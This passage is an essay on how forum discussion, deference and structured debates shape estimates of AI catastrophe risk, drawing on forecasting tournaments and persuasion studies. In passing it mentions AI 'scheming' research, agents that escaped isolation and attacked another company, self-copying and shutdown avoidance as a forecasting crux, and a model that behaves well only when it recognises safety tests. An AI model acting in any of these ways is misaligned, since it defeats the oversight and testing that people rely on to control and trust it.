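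Some of the best evidence on what debate does to arguments comes from a puzzle with four cards, such as E, K, 4 and 7. Each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other, and people must choose which cards to turn over to test the rule that a vowel always has an even number behind it. The answer is E and 7, but most people choose E and 4. In a 1998 study by David Moshman and Molly Geil, 9% of students working alone solved it, compared with 75% of small groups. In a later experiment, Mercier and colleagues showed people their own earlier arguments as if another participant had written them. More than half of those who didn't notice rejected the arguments.

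Yudkowsky, who has no degree, could publish on a blog and have an economics professor look for flaws the same day. Forums also gave the subject attention when universities did not. In 2013, Häggström wrote that mainstream discussion almost entirely ignored Hanson and Yudkowsky. The AI professor David Krueger told the publication Transformer that until quite recently most academics dismissed this kind of research as "very fringe".

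People recognise the answer to the card puzzle as soon as someone explains it, whereas nobody can demonstrate in a comment what a superintelligent system would do. A clever but wrong argument about such a system may therefore survive for years. Mercier and Sperber's theory also depends on disagreement, because people who already accept a conclusion have little reason to attack the arguments for it.

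### Which arguments people look for

In January 2023 the forecaster Nuño Sempere published a post on why estimates such as an 80% chance of AI catastrophe made him uneasy. One reason was that people discover and pass on arguments for one side more than the other. Suppose there are 20 good arguments on each side of a question, but people on one side search much harder and find 15 of theirs, while the other side finds 5. A fair-minded reader who weighs all 20 published arguments will conclude that the first side is much stronger, even though nobody has misled her.

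People put more effort into arguing that AI is dangerous than into arguing the opposite. Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), reports that Coefficient Giving has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on what the funder calls "navigating transformative AI". Few people are paid to look for reasons to worry less, and Swoboda and colleagues found that academics had given the popular arguments against existential risk little or no attention. Outreach may add to the imbalance. *Ideas for improving epistemics in AI safety outreach* warns that organisers have an incentive to recruit people without checking whether their arguments are solid, and that some recruits have never engaged with strong counterarguments.

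The same funder has also paid for criticism. In 2023, Open Philanthropy ran a contest for essays that might change its views on AI, and one prize winner argued that AI systems are less than 1% likely to become deceptive by default. AI companies could also easily afford to commission the missing counterarguments. Sempere's point is a good reason to distrust an impression based on the number of arguments, but it doesn't weaken any particular argument. Sempere still thinks the risk is important, but objects to treating catastrophe as almost certain.

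### Like-minded groups

When people who lean the same way discuss a question, they usually end up leaning further in that direction. Psychologists call this group polarization. In 2005, David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie brought together about 60 people from liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs, both in Colorado. Small groups from the same city discussed three issues, including whether the United States should sign a treaty on global warming. The Boulder groups became more liberal and the Colorado Springs groups more conservative, even in their anonymous answers afterwards. Opinions within each group also became more alike.

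One explanation is that people who share an opinion know more arguments for it than against it, so when they talk, each mostly hears new reasons to believe it. Another is that each wants to be at least as committed as the others. Both could happen on a forum whose users joined because they were worried about AI.

Moving further in the same direction can also be correct. Suppose five people start with even odds on a claim, and each then finds separate evidence that makes it 70% likely, or odds of 7 to 3. Once they have shared their evidence, the odds should be

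(7/3)⁵ ≈ 69 to 1,

so all five should be almost 99% sure. But if they had all read the same essay, sharing it would add nothing, and they should stay at 70%. A forum user who grows more confident after talking to friends therefore needs to know whether they told her anything new, which is difficult when most of them have read the same few authors.

### Bubbles and echo chambers

In a 2020 paper, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen distinguished epistemic bubbles from echo chambers, which people often confuse. Members of an epistemic bubble don't hear some relevant voices, perhaps just because their friends don't quote them. Members of an echo chamber may hear outsiders but have learned to distrust them. Showing people what they have missed can burst a bubble, but it may backfire in an echo chamber, because members have often heard in advance why outsiders will disagree. For example, if a trusted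 writer has told them that anyone who makes money from AI will deny the danger, every denial from a company seems to prove the writer right.

The AI safety community has clear features of a bubble. Krueger listed the reasons that researchers outside universities gave for not publishing in ordinary machine-learning venues. Transformer quotes one of them: "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me." To join the Alignment Forum, even a professional alignment researcher must earn the trust of existing members. But members read critics. Hanson has about as much say as Yudkowsky in the book of their 2008 debate, which Yudkowsky's own institute published.

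Nguyen's description can also fit the other side. Naomi Saphra, a researcher at Harvard University, told Transformer that academics were as wary of the field as people are of a stranger who wants to convert them. Academics who refuse to read an argument for that reason are also dismissing it because of who is making it. People on either side can usefully try to name someone in the other camp whose change of mind would matter. Anyone who can't may be in an echo chamber.

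### Copying earlier opinions

The model of an information cascade, in which people speak in turn and copy those before them, applies to forum votes too. Suppose each reader's private impression of a post is right 70% of the time. The first two readers are both right with probability 0.7² = 0.49 and both wrong with probability 0.3² = 0.09. So there is a 9% chance that the first two are both wrong and everyone after them follows. If the first two disagree, the next pair starts afresh, which raises the chance that the crowd eventually settles on the wrong answer to

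0.09 / (0.09 + 0.49) ≈ 16%.

Votes influence later votes. In an experiment published in 2013, Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor gave a single upvote to randomly chosen new comments on a news-discussion site. The first person to see such a comment was 32% more likely to upvote it, and its final score was 25% higher on average. When the researchers gave comments a downvote instead, later readers corrected the score. The experiment measured scores rather than beliefs, but people are more likely to read a post with a high score.

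In the cascade model, people see only each other's conclusions. On a forum they can also give reasons. If a third reader explains why they think an argument is wrong, the fourth can assess that explanation as well as the earlier readers' conclusions. Long comments can therefore stop a cascade, while votes, signatures and one-line endorsements strengthen it.

### Whether to defer to Yudkowsky

People also adopt the views of famous writers. In April 2022 Yudkowsky wrote on LessWrong that humanity was almost certain to lose to AI and could only try to "die with dignity". Ben Garfinkel, who studies AI governance, noticed that the post alarmed many people although it contained no substantial new arguments, and he doubted that it would have had nearly as much effect if anyone else had written it. In *On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates* (June 2022), Garfinkel argued that people should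 not defer to Yudkowsky about the size of the risk more than they would to anyone else who is intelligent and has thought about it for a long time.

Garfinkel's evidence was a series of dramatic predictions by Yudkowsky. In 1999, aged about 20, Yudkowsky guessed that transformative nanotechnology would arrive by 2010, and thought it would probably destroy humanity unless superintelligence came first. In 2001 he expected his small team to build an AI that surpassed humans, probably around 2008 or 2010. In a live debate with Hanson in 2011, he imagined a few programmers making the decisive breakthrough in a basement with little computing power. Recent progress in AI has instead depended on enormous amounts of computing power and data. Garfinkel called his own examples cherry-picked. He estimated the risk this century at a low to middle single-digit percentage, which he described as extremely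 high.

A fairer sample would include Yudkowsky's successes. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* tries to avoid cherry-picking by judging both men only on the book of their debates. It finds that Yudkowsky was right to dismiss Cyc, a hand-built database of facts that Hanson thought promising, and that Hanson was closer to right about the importance of computing power. Overall, it puts Hanson slightly ahead. The scorer complained that clear predictions were painful to find in 700 pages, which is a serious fault in a debate about the future.

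The AI researcher Richard Ngo replied to Garfinkel that a mixed record is "the price of entry" for anyone who breaks new ground. Most people have no embarrassing predictions about AI because they never made any large claims. Ngo agreed that Yudkowsky was overconfident but thought that people should correct for this and then still give his general outlook considerable weight. For example, suppose Yudkowsky is 90% sure of some key claims that Ngo thinks only 10% likely. Ngo would halve the 90% for overconfidence and give the result a weight of 30%, keeping 70% for his own view:

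0.3 × 0.45 + 0.7 × 0.1 ≈ 0.2.

That doubles his original 10%, and he thought a factor of two would rarely change a decision about a grant.

Rohin Shah, another AI researcher, answered that the differences are often far larger. If AI is 99.99% certain to kill everyone, preventing an extinction-level pandemic matters in only one future out of 10,000, but if the chance is below 50%, it matters in more than half. Someone dividing money between AI and biological threats therefore cannot treat the two probabilities as roughly the same.

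Garfinkel later conceded that he had not properly defended his overall conclusion and that he might drop one of his examples. He still insisted that the first person to take an idea seriously isn't necessarily the best judge of whether it is true, since that person may be early because they are overconfident. Ngo's advice seems right for a researcher choosing what to read, because one original idea can make up for several bad forecasts. Garfinkel's advice is more useful to a legislator who wants a probability, because she needs accuracy more than originality.

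### Keeping two numbers apart

As Gregory Lewis suggests, forum users can partly remedy the problem of copied opinions by sharing their own impressions and keeping them separate from the views they reach after deferring to others.

Suppose that a famous writer puts a risk at 50% and that nine other people, judging for themselves, put it at 5%. Each of the nine then moves halfway towards the writer, to 27.5%. A newcomer who averages the ten stated opinions gets

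(9 × 27.5% + 50%) / 10 ≈ 30%.

If the nine had reported their own impressions, her average would have been 9.5%. Because they all deferred to the writer, he has more than half of the influence on her average instead of a tenth. Ngo warned of this in his reply to Garfinkel, describing people who defer to people who are themselves deferring to others.

In 2008 Yudkowsky used a coin toss to show why it matters what evidence a stated probability includes. Someone has evidence that makes heads 80% likely, or odds of 4 to 1. He tells a colleague, who replies that she now thinks heads is 25% likely, or 1 to 3. If she has taken his evidence fully into account, her own evidence must favour tails by 12 to 1, and he should accept her 25%. But if she ignored what he told her, her own evidence favours tails by only 3 to 1, and he should combine it with his to get odds of 4 to 3, or 57%. He can't know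 which answer is right unless she says whether her 25% includes his evidence.

The mathematician Robert Aumann proved that two perfectly rational people with the same starting assumptions cannot go on disagreeing once each knows the other's probability and knows that this knowledge is shared. Hanson and Yudkowsky both knew this theorem but kept disagreeing. Häggström doubted that this made either of them irrational, because they may have started with different assumptions and nobody knows which are correct. Yudkowsky thought that in practice such disputes end with each person psychoanalysing the other.

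Reporting two numbers cannot remove influence that people don't notice. Someone who has read LessWrong for ten years has learned there which scenarios sound plausible, so even her own impression is heavily influenced by other people. It also takes some courage to post an impression that differs from everyone else's, especially under a real name.

### Arguments with many steps

A forum is a good place to build a long argument, because one writer can take the last one's conclusion as a premise. This makes errors easy to accumulate. If a catastrophe requires six things to happen, and each has an 80% chance given that the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all six is

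0.8⁶ ≈ 26%.

A reader who found every step convincing might have expected a much higher figure. In 2021 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith set out a six-step argument of this kind for Open Philanthropy, from whether people can build powerful AI agents by 2070 to whether such agents would permanently disempower humanity. He gave the steps probabilities between 40% and 95%, and their product was about 5%. (He later raised his estimate to more than 10%.)

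The most common mistake in such calculations is to judge each step separately, as if the steps were independent. Suppose there is a 75% chance that AI is difficult to control, in which case each of six steps has a 95% chance, and a 25% chance that it is easy, in which case each has a 35% chance. Each step is then 80% likely on average, as before. But the chance of all six is

0.75 × 0.95⁶ + 0.25 × 0.35⁶ ≈ 55%.

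Yudkowsky calls it the "multiple-stage fallacy" when someone lists many steps and gives each too low a probability. His example was a 2015 estimate by the statistician Nate Silver, who named six hurdles between Donald Trump and the Republican nomination, gave him a 50% chance at each, and arrived at about 2%. Trump won. One result doesn't prove that the estimate was unreasonable, but a candidate who has cleared four hurdles is stronger than he looked at the start, so his chances at the fifth should be higher.

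Another reply is that a catastrophe could happen in more than one way. With three independent routes, each 26% likely, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.74³ ≈ 59%. But the routes to an AI catastrophe are not independent, since almost all of them require people to build very capable systems and lose control of them. Nate Soares reversed the argument in 2022 by saying that survival, rather than catastrophe, needs many things to go right. If it needs six things, each 80% likely, the chance of catastrophe is 74%.

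A writer can therefore get a low estimate of the risk by dividing catastrophe into steps, or a high one by dividing survival into steps. Doing the calculation both ways is a useful check, because the two probabilities should add up to 100%. If they don't, at least one of the lists is wrong. Sempere also worried that many steps use loose concepts such as "goal" or "intelligence". If these don't apply to real AI systems in the way people imagine, several steps could fail together, and multiplying the probabilities would not correct for this.

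### Forums and peer review

In peer review, an editor asks a few specialists to criticise a paper before publication. It is slow for a field where new models appear every few months. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the research group Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, and some overworked reviewers now hand the job to ChatGPT.

Reviewers also miss a lot, and they often disagree. In 1998 Fiona Godlee and her colleagues inserted eight weaknesses into a medical paper and sent it to more than 400 reviewers for the *British Medical Journal*. Those who replied found about two on average. In 2014 the organisers of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees judge the same 166 papers independently. One committee rejected more than half of the papers that the other accepted.

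Peer review is good at exposing work to people who don't share the author's assumptions and may know older research. According to Transformer, some language researchers are frustrated that newcomers who study the inner workings of AI models "reinvent" existing methods because they hardly engage with academic venues. A group of critics compared studies of AI "scheming", in which systems appear to deceive people in pursuit of hidden goals, with the ape-language research of 50 years ago, in which researchers read too much into what their animals did. A LessWrong reader who already expects AI to scheme is less likely than a sceptical reviewer to ask for another control experiment.

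Forum readers are better at finding gaps in abstract reasoning. Yudkowsky's 2016 introduction to AI risk made "coherence arguments" central. These use a theorem about rational choice to support the idea that capable AI systems will pursue goals single-mindedly. Shah replied on the Alignment Forum in 2018 that any behaviour can be described as pursuing some goal, so the theorem alone predicts very little. Garfinkel reports that this criticism convinced at least one prominent researcher and that people now rarely use the argument. The criticism would probably have taken longer to have this effect in journals, where few people were writing about the subject.

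A journal editor has to find reviewers for a paper, but nobody has to review a forum post. A post may attract a hundred comments or none, and its author can ignore the best of them. An outsider who sees a paper in a good journal can assume that a few specialists have read it closely, even if they missed some errors. The same reader can't tell from a score of 200 on LessWrong whether any specialist has read the post, or whether most voters read past the first paragraph.

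## Whether structured debate brings the two sides together

People who argue about AI on forums rarely write down what they believed beforehand, so it is hard to tell whether the argument changed anyone's mind. A few researchers have tested this by asking people how likely a disaster was, exposing them to arguments over periods ranging from a few minutes to four months, and then asking again.

### A tournament with prizes for persuasion

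The largest of these experiments was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of June to October 2022, whose organisers also ran the public survey in which odds produced much lower answers than percentages. The Forecasting Research Institute, which the psychologist Philip Tetlock co-founded, recruited 80 experts and 89 superforecasters. Only 32 of the experts specialised in AI. The rest worked on biological, nuclear or climate risks, or on threats to humanity in general. (A summary of the AI results that Rose Hadshar wrote with the institute swaps the two groups' sizes, but its own tables include 88 superforecasters.)

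Participants first forecast alone and wrote down their reasons, then joined teams of only experts or only superforecasters. In the third stage the organisers merged these into mixed teams, and in the fourth each team read another team's summary of its reasoning. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* explains that nobody could collect a prize for correctly predicting extinction, so most of the prize money rewarded arguments that persuaded other participants, accurate forecasts of smaller events such as a limited nuclear exchange, and correct guesses about what other people would predict.

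The table gives the median forecasts for AI. A catastrophe here means that AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction means that fewer than 5,000 people are left.

| Median forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Extinction, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
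| Extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

The experts' estimate of the probability of extinction is 200 times the superforecasters' for 2030 but about eight times for 2100. This suggests that the two groups disagree partly about when the danger will arrive.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that few people in either group changed their minds over four months of discussion, even among the most active participants. It also reports that people who gave high estimates of the risk from AI tended to give high estimates for nuclear weapons and biological threats, so something more general than their opinion of AI was affecting their answers.

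After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence, meaning cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, would exist by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' rose from 2% to 6%. The experts' median was still six times the superforecasters', so disagreement about how soon such AI will arrive can explain only a small part of the gap.

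The two groups agreed much more about how to spend money. When asked to divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to prevent existential risks, both gave AI the largest share. The superforecasters did this even though they thought a nuclear catastrophe was almost twice as likely as an AI catastrophe, perhaps because they believed AI risk had been underfunded.

### Predicting the other forecasters

For questions about events after 2030, the organisers used reciprocal scoring. Each participant gave a forecast and also predicted what the experts and the superforecasters would say. Participants scored higher the closer these predictions were to the groups' actual answers. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had proposed measures of this kind in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* because ordinary tournaments need prompt feedback, which rare catastrophes do not provide.

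Reciprocal scoring measures how well people predict the judgments of careful forecasters, in the hope that those who do this well are also good at judging the events themselves. Hadshar cites evidence that people with high reciprocal scores tend to be more accurate on short-range questions, but nobody knows whether this holds for forecasts out to 2100.

The participants who best predicted other people's forecasts gave the lowest estimates of risk. Among AI experts in the top fifth on this measure, the median probability of extinction by 2100 was 0.24%, less than a tenth of the figure for all AI experts, though this group had five people. The superforecasters outscored the experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters' forecasts; both groups predicted the experts' forecasts equally well. Superforecasters are a small community and have discussed forecasts with each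 other for years, so the score partly reflects how well they know their colleagues.

Reciprocal scoring also cannot reward originality. A participant who noticed a fatal flaw in everyone else's reasoning would still have scored best by predicting the others' flawed answer.

### Eight weeks of discussion among 22 people

Several participants later blamed the tournament's format for the stalemate. One recalled that experts and superforecasters met only after months of work, when many had lost interest, and wondered whether loyalty to their earlier teams had made people stubborn. Another said they had never changed their mind in a written comment thread and wanted calls instead. A third had a dozen teammates, most of them anonymous, and often waited more than a week for a reply.

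A second experiment, in April and May 2023, removed several of these obstacles. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (a version appeared in *Risk Analysis* in 2025), describes an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. The team recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics. The worried participants were all specialists, recommended by staff at the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, and by others in effective altruism. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were specialists.

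For eight weeks, the participants read background material, made forecasts, and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31. They estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The team defined this as extinction, or a collapse in which the population stayed below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. The definition excludes an AI takeover that leaves billions of people alive and prosperous, although many who warn about AI fear that kind of permanent loss of control.

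The worried group's median estimate fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The sceptics had little influence on the worried group's change. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because politicians and the public had started paying attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the disagreement: poor engagement or misunderstanding, different expectations for the years up to 2030, different expectations for the longer term, and general differences in outlook.

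The researchers found moderate evidence against misunderstanding as the explanation for the disagreement, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well. But a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's online account noticed at least one significant gap. The worried group began its own summary with the claim that survival requires many things to go right, some of them unlikely, and the sceptics left this claim out when they described the worried group's position. Soares made this argument in 2022, and it may be the most important one to understand.

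This amount of movement may not be unusual for adversarial collaborations. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars from various such projects whether they or their opponents had changed their beliefs. About 34% of the answers described some change, 24% described none, and 41% amounted to "it's complicated".

### Why no single discovery would close the gap

The 22 participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their view of the larger dispute. They wanted ones that would be answered by 2030. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would reduce the gap within the median pair of one worried participant and one sceptic by roughly 5% on average, from 22.7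 percentage points to about 21.5.

That sounds like stubbornness, but much of it follows from the mathematics of probability. Someone's present estimate *p* has to equal the average of what they would believe after a yes and after a no, weighted by the chance *q* they give to a yes:

*p* = *q* × *p*(yes) + (1 − *q*) × *p*(no).

Imagine that a worried person puts the risk at 25% and a sceptic puts it at 1%, and that both see a 20% chance that METR will find such a system. After a yes, the worried person would go up to 45% and the sceptic to 4.2%. After a no, they would drop to 20% and 0.2%. The gap would then be 40.8 points after a yes and 19.8 after a no, and the average is

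0.2 × 40.8 + 0.8 × 19.8 = 24,

which is exactly the gap they have now. The average can shrink only if the two disagree about how likely a yes is. The institute makes a similar point in its online account: if a question existed that would bring the two sides much closer, they would probably disagree less already.

People can therefore change their minds a lot even when the gap between them is expected to shrink only slightly. In one illustration by Rosenberg and colleagues, someone who starts at 25% would fall to 6.2% after one answer and rise to 29.7% after the other.

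The worried participants most wanted to know about progress in alignment research, which tries to give AI systems the goals their makers intend. The sceptics most wanted to know about new lethal technologies and real cases of AI systems seeking power in harmful ways. News that would reassure one group might therefore mean little to the other. Neither group expected to learn much about the risk from AI's effects on the economy in the next few years or its progress on many ordinary tasks, though much of the public argument is about these topics.

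The sceptics generally found theoretical arguments unpersuasive but said that real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would change their minds. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, in which agents got past their isolation and attacked another company, is roughly such a demonstration. It does not settle the METR question, because it did not show that the agents could copy themselves, earn enough to pay for their own operation and survive attempts to switch them off.

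### Agreement over a thousand years

The two groups' forecasts were much closer when Rosenberg and colleagues asked about a wider range of harms over the next thousand years, including extinction, the loss of half the population, and a fall in people's average well-being to below 4 on a scale of 10. The median probability given to at least one of these outcomes was 40% in the worried group and 30% among the sceptics.

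Both groups also thought there was about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people this century at the thinking involved in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. But the worried group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. Some sceptics argued that AI would also need strong physical abilities to do severe damage, and that many tasks would still require people.

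The two sides agree over a thousand years partly because the question is broader. If the sceptics' 30% were spread evenly over that time, about 2.3% would fall before 2100, nearly twenty times their 0.12% for an existential catastrophe. They may expect most of the trouble to come later, but more likely they also think most of these bad outcomes would stop well short of extinction. The figures may also be imprecise. Nobody has practice in forecasting the year 3000, and people who think things could easily go wrong but have no idea how would naturally answer 30% or 40%.

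For a government, the timing of the risk matters more than the agreement between the two sides. If the sceptics are right, it has centuries to learn from smaller accidents. Yet some sceptics did not think their low estimates justified doing nothing. One called a 1% risk high, and another thought a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity called for the same response as a 25% chance.

### Audiences that change their minds

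Members of the public change their estimates more readily than these participants did. At Nate Soares's Harvard talk in March 2026, 89 people gave an estimate before and after the event. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, answered questions from the physicist Greg Kestin for 35, and then took audience questions. Kestin raised counterarguments, such as that chatbots learn from human writing and may therefore be better at understanding what people want. Kestin, who moderated the event, and Soares then wrote the paper about it themselves.

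The average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or a similar loss of human power rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people did not change their answer. Of the 35 who did, 29 raised it.

| How much they had heard before | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
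| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The newcomers had started with estimates similar to everyone else's, so by the end the people who knew least tended to be the most worried. The newcomers' confidence also rose the most. Kestin and Soares take rising confidence as a sign that people had really changed their beliefs. That is plausible, but a one-sided sales pitch can also make people more confident. The fall among the experts comes from two people.

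The organisers had no comparison group, such as an audience that heard a sceptic instead. Forty people answered only the first survey, and if some of them left because they were unimpressed, the average rise is too large. The organisers also waited until after the talk to ask people how much they had known beforehand, and by then some may have realised that they had known less than they thought.

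At a Munk Debate in Toronto in June 2023, Yoshua Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark argued that AI research poses an existential threat, and Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell argued that it does not. Both sides had equal time. About two-thirds of the audience agreed with Bengio and Tegmark beforehand, and that share fell by a few percentage points. The side that changes more minds wins a Munk Debate, so LeCun and Mitchell won, although most of the audience still disagreed with them. The totals don't show how many people switched sides. A net loss of three points could mean that 3% of the audience switched to LeCun's side and nobody switched to Bengio's, or that 20% switched to LeCun's and 17% to Bengio's.

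AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes a more controlled attempt, which its organisers call small and scrappy. They surveyed about 570 Americans in four rounds, 500 of them in the main one. Each person estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause extinction or a substantial loss of human power, read one short argument, and estimated the chance again. The ten real arguments included one that AI would dominate people as people dominate other animals, and another that AI would speed up the invention of dangerous technologies. As a control, some people read an argument that AI might contribute a lot to making music.

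In the main round, 20% of people raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% did not change it. The average rose by about 1.3 percentage points. Roughly 100 people moved up and 75 moved down, but this difference could be due to chance, since 175 coin tosses would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in fifteen.

In the first round, each argument came with a short list of counterarguments, and 21 people lowered their estimates while only 7 raised them. When the organisers removed the counterarguments in later rounds, estimates rose overall. They did not assign people to the two versions at random, so something else may have differed between the rounds. Still, the simplest explanation is that many readers moved towards whatever they had read last.

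The most worrying part of the study is the control, an argument about music that readers rated the third most compelling of the eleven, although it gave them no reason to fear anything. It did badly at raising their estimates of the risk, which is a little reassuring. The argument from expert opinion did worst at that. It said that typical experts and forecasters put the risk at about 0.4% to 5%, and the median reader had started at 11%, so deferring to the experts would have lowered that reader's estimate.

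### Why newcomers move and the well-read do not

An argument provides new information only the first time someone hears it. People who have read a book like Soares's have already taken its main points into account, so hearing them again in a lecture should not make them more worried. For a newcomer, the same points are new evidence and can reasonably change their estimate of the risk. On this view, both kinds of listener at Harvard behaved sensibly.

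Newcomers also lack the counterarguments. A specialist who hears that AI would dominate us as we dominate other species may remember the replies that AI Impacts lists, such as that elephants are far more intelligent than beetles but do not dominate them. A newcomer has only a few minutes to come up with such a reply unaided. If LeCun had given the Harvard talk, the newcomers might well have moved furthest in the other direction.

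Well-read people have also sorted themselves into camps. The adversarial collaboration recruited people because they disagreed strongly. Anyone the sceptics' arguments could easily persuade had probably heard them by 2023 and was no longer worried enough to be included. The organisers therefore left out the people most likely to change their minds.

None of this shows who is right. Newcomers move towards a persuasive speaker whether or not the argument is sound, and the well-read may stay put because they have found the flaw in it or because they no longer listen. Agreement would not have settled the matter either. When the tournament asked how much computing power the largest AI experiments would use by 2030, the experts' forecasts started far above the superforecasters' and moved down towards them during the discussion. One forum commenter later argued that the experts' first forecast had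 already been too low and that the revised one was worse.

### What keeps the two sides apart

The sceptics in the collaboration started by assuming that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from the history of species, in which the arrival of clever humans was followed by the extinction of large mammals on most continents. People who start this far apart can accept the same evidence and still disagree. If evidence doubles the odds of catastrophe for everyone, someone at 25% moves to 40% and someone at 0.1% moves to 0.2%. Both have responded correctly, but the gap between them has grown from about 25 percentage points to about 40. The evidence would have to multiply the odds by more than 300 to bring the sceptic up to 25%.

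Both starting points are reasonable. "Things change slowly" is an excellent rule for most questions, and following it probably helped many superforecasters earn the title. But it would have failed at the few moments in history when things changed fast, and the two sides disagree about whether AI will bring another. The superforecasters' skill doesn't settle this, because the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that they have done about as well as the experts on the tournament questions with known outcomes.

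The worried group also put more trust in theoretical arguments with several steps. A commenter on the institute's account thought this came from the position they were defending and had little to do with taste. Sceptics can point out that no technology has ever wiped out humanity, while anyone who predicts a break with history has to explain how it would happen. Another commenter accepted this explanation but replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, whatever the reason for making them. He added that an argument is probably not strong enough to be an exception if it fails to persuade a group with good forecasting records. This is a fair warning, but its force depends on how well suited the group was to judge the argument, and superforecasters earned their records on questions that mostly resolved within two years.

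Recruitment also shaped the results. In the tournament, about 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of effective altruists, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half of the experts and a fifth of the superforecasters dropped out. The experts who finished a long, tiring project about human extinction may have been unusually convinced that the subject mattered. The two sides may also differ in temperament. In the collaboration, the sceptics met more deadlines and spent longer on each question, which suggested to the institute that they were more conscientious, and some early reviewers guessed that the worried group was more open to new experiences. Either trait could influence how somebody reacts to a strange idea, whether or not the idea is true.

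The tournament's organisers favour an explanation based on motives. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggest that people seek evidence that confirms their views, and do so more freely when no result will come soon enough to embarrass them. They point out that the participants most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, and that these participants overestimated how worried the others were.

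Both findings have more innocent explanations. A person who expects the danger to come from systems that do not exist yet should give ordinary forecasts for next year and alarming ones for 2100. People who work among worried colleagues will overestimate how common worry is, just as people in a rich suburb may overestimate the average income. Specialists whose careers depend on the danger do have a motive to confirm it. Superforecasters have less at stake, though a group known for sober estimates may be reluctant to say that the world could end.

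Different starting assumptions and selective recruitment seem to explain most of the stalemate. The format explains less, because the two sides still disagreed after moving from comment threads to video calls.

Participants in both camps also said that learning whether their own peers had changed their minds by 2030 would be highly informative. Rosenberg and colleagues think the most likely reason is that a trusted colleague's change of mind would signal surprising new evidence. Relying on peers in this way is sensible as long as somebody in each camp is still examining the evidence directly. If most members look to each other instead, a camp could hold its position for years after the evidence has turned against it, and then abandon it all at once.

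## What forecasts that have come due show about each group

Nobody can check a forecast of human extinction in time for the result to be useful, but the people who make these forecasts have also predicted test scores, prices and company revenues, and many of those results are now known.

### When experience produces skill

In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein set out to explain their disagreement about experts' intuitions and found that they mostly agreed. Kahneman, a psychologist, had spent much of his career showing that such intuitions are often wrong, while Klein had spent his studying fire commanders and nurses whose intuitions were often right.

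Kahneman and Klein trust an expert's intuition if the situation contains reliable signs of what will happen next and the expert has had enough practice and feedback to learn them. Nurses in one intensive care unit could tell that a newborn had a dangerous infection before blood tests detected it, although at first they couldn't explain how. There were signs of infection, and the nurses had seen enough sick babies to learn them. By contrast, Philip Tetlock found that political experts' long-range forecasts were no better than those of untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein think such forecasting is impossible because history is too complex.

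Feeling certain about a judgment is a poor guide to whether it is right. As a young army psychologist, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training. He remained convinced that he understood each one, even after statistics showed that his assessments predicted almost nothing.

Some AI work meets both conditions. An engineer who changes how a model is trained may see the result within days, and can do this hundreds of times in a career. People who forecast next year's test scores get feedback much less often, but the trends have been fairly regular. Effects on employment or politics take years to appear and have many other causes. Nobody has had practice predicting whether people would keep control of a superintelligent system.

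Kahneman and Klein call such uneven skill "fractionated expertise" and think most professionals have it. Weather forecasters, for instance, predict rain better than hail.

Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein describe an early 20th-century doctor who often sensed which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, so he spread the disease and made his predictions come true. If an AI model has learned to recognise safety tests and behaves well only during them, every test it passes will make the company's staff more confident without good reason.

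### How to score a probability

Forecasters often grade probabilities with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 80% therefore scores

(0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens, and

(0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not.

Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Forecasters get the best score on average by stating the probability they really believe.

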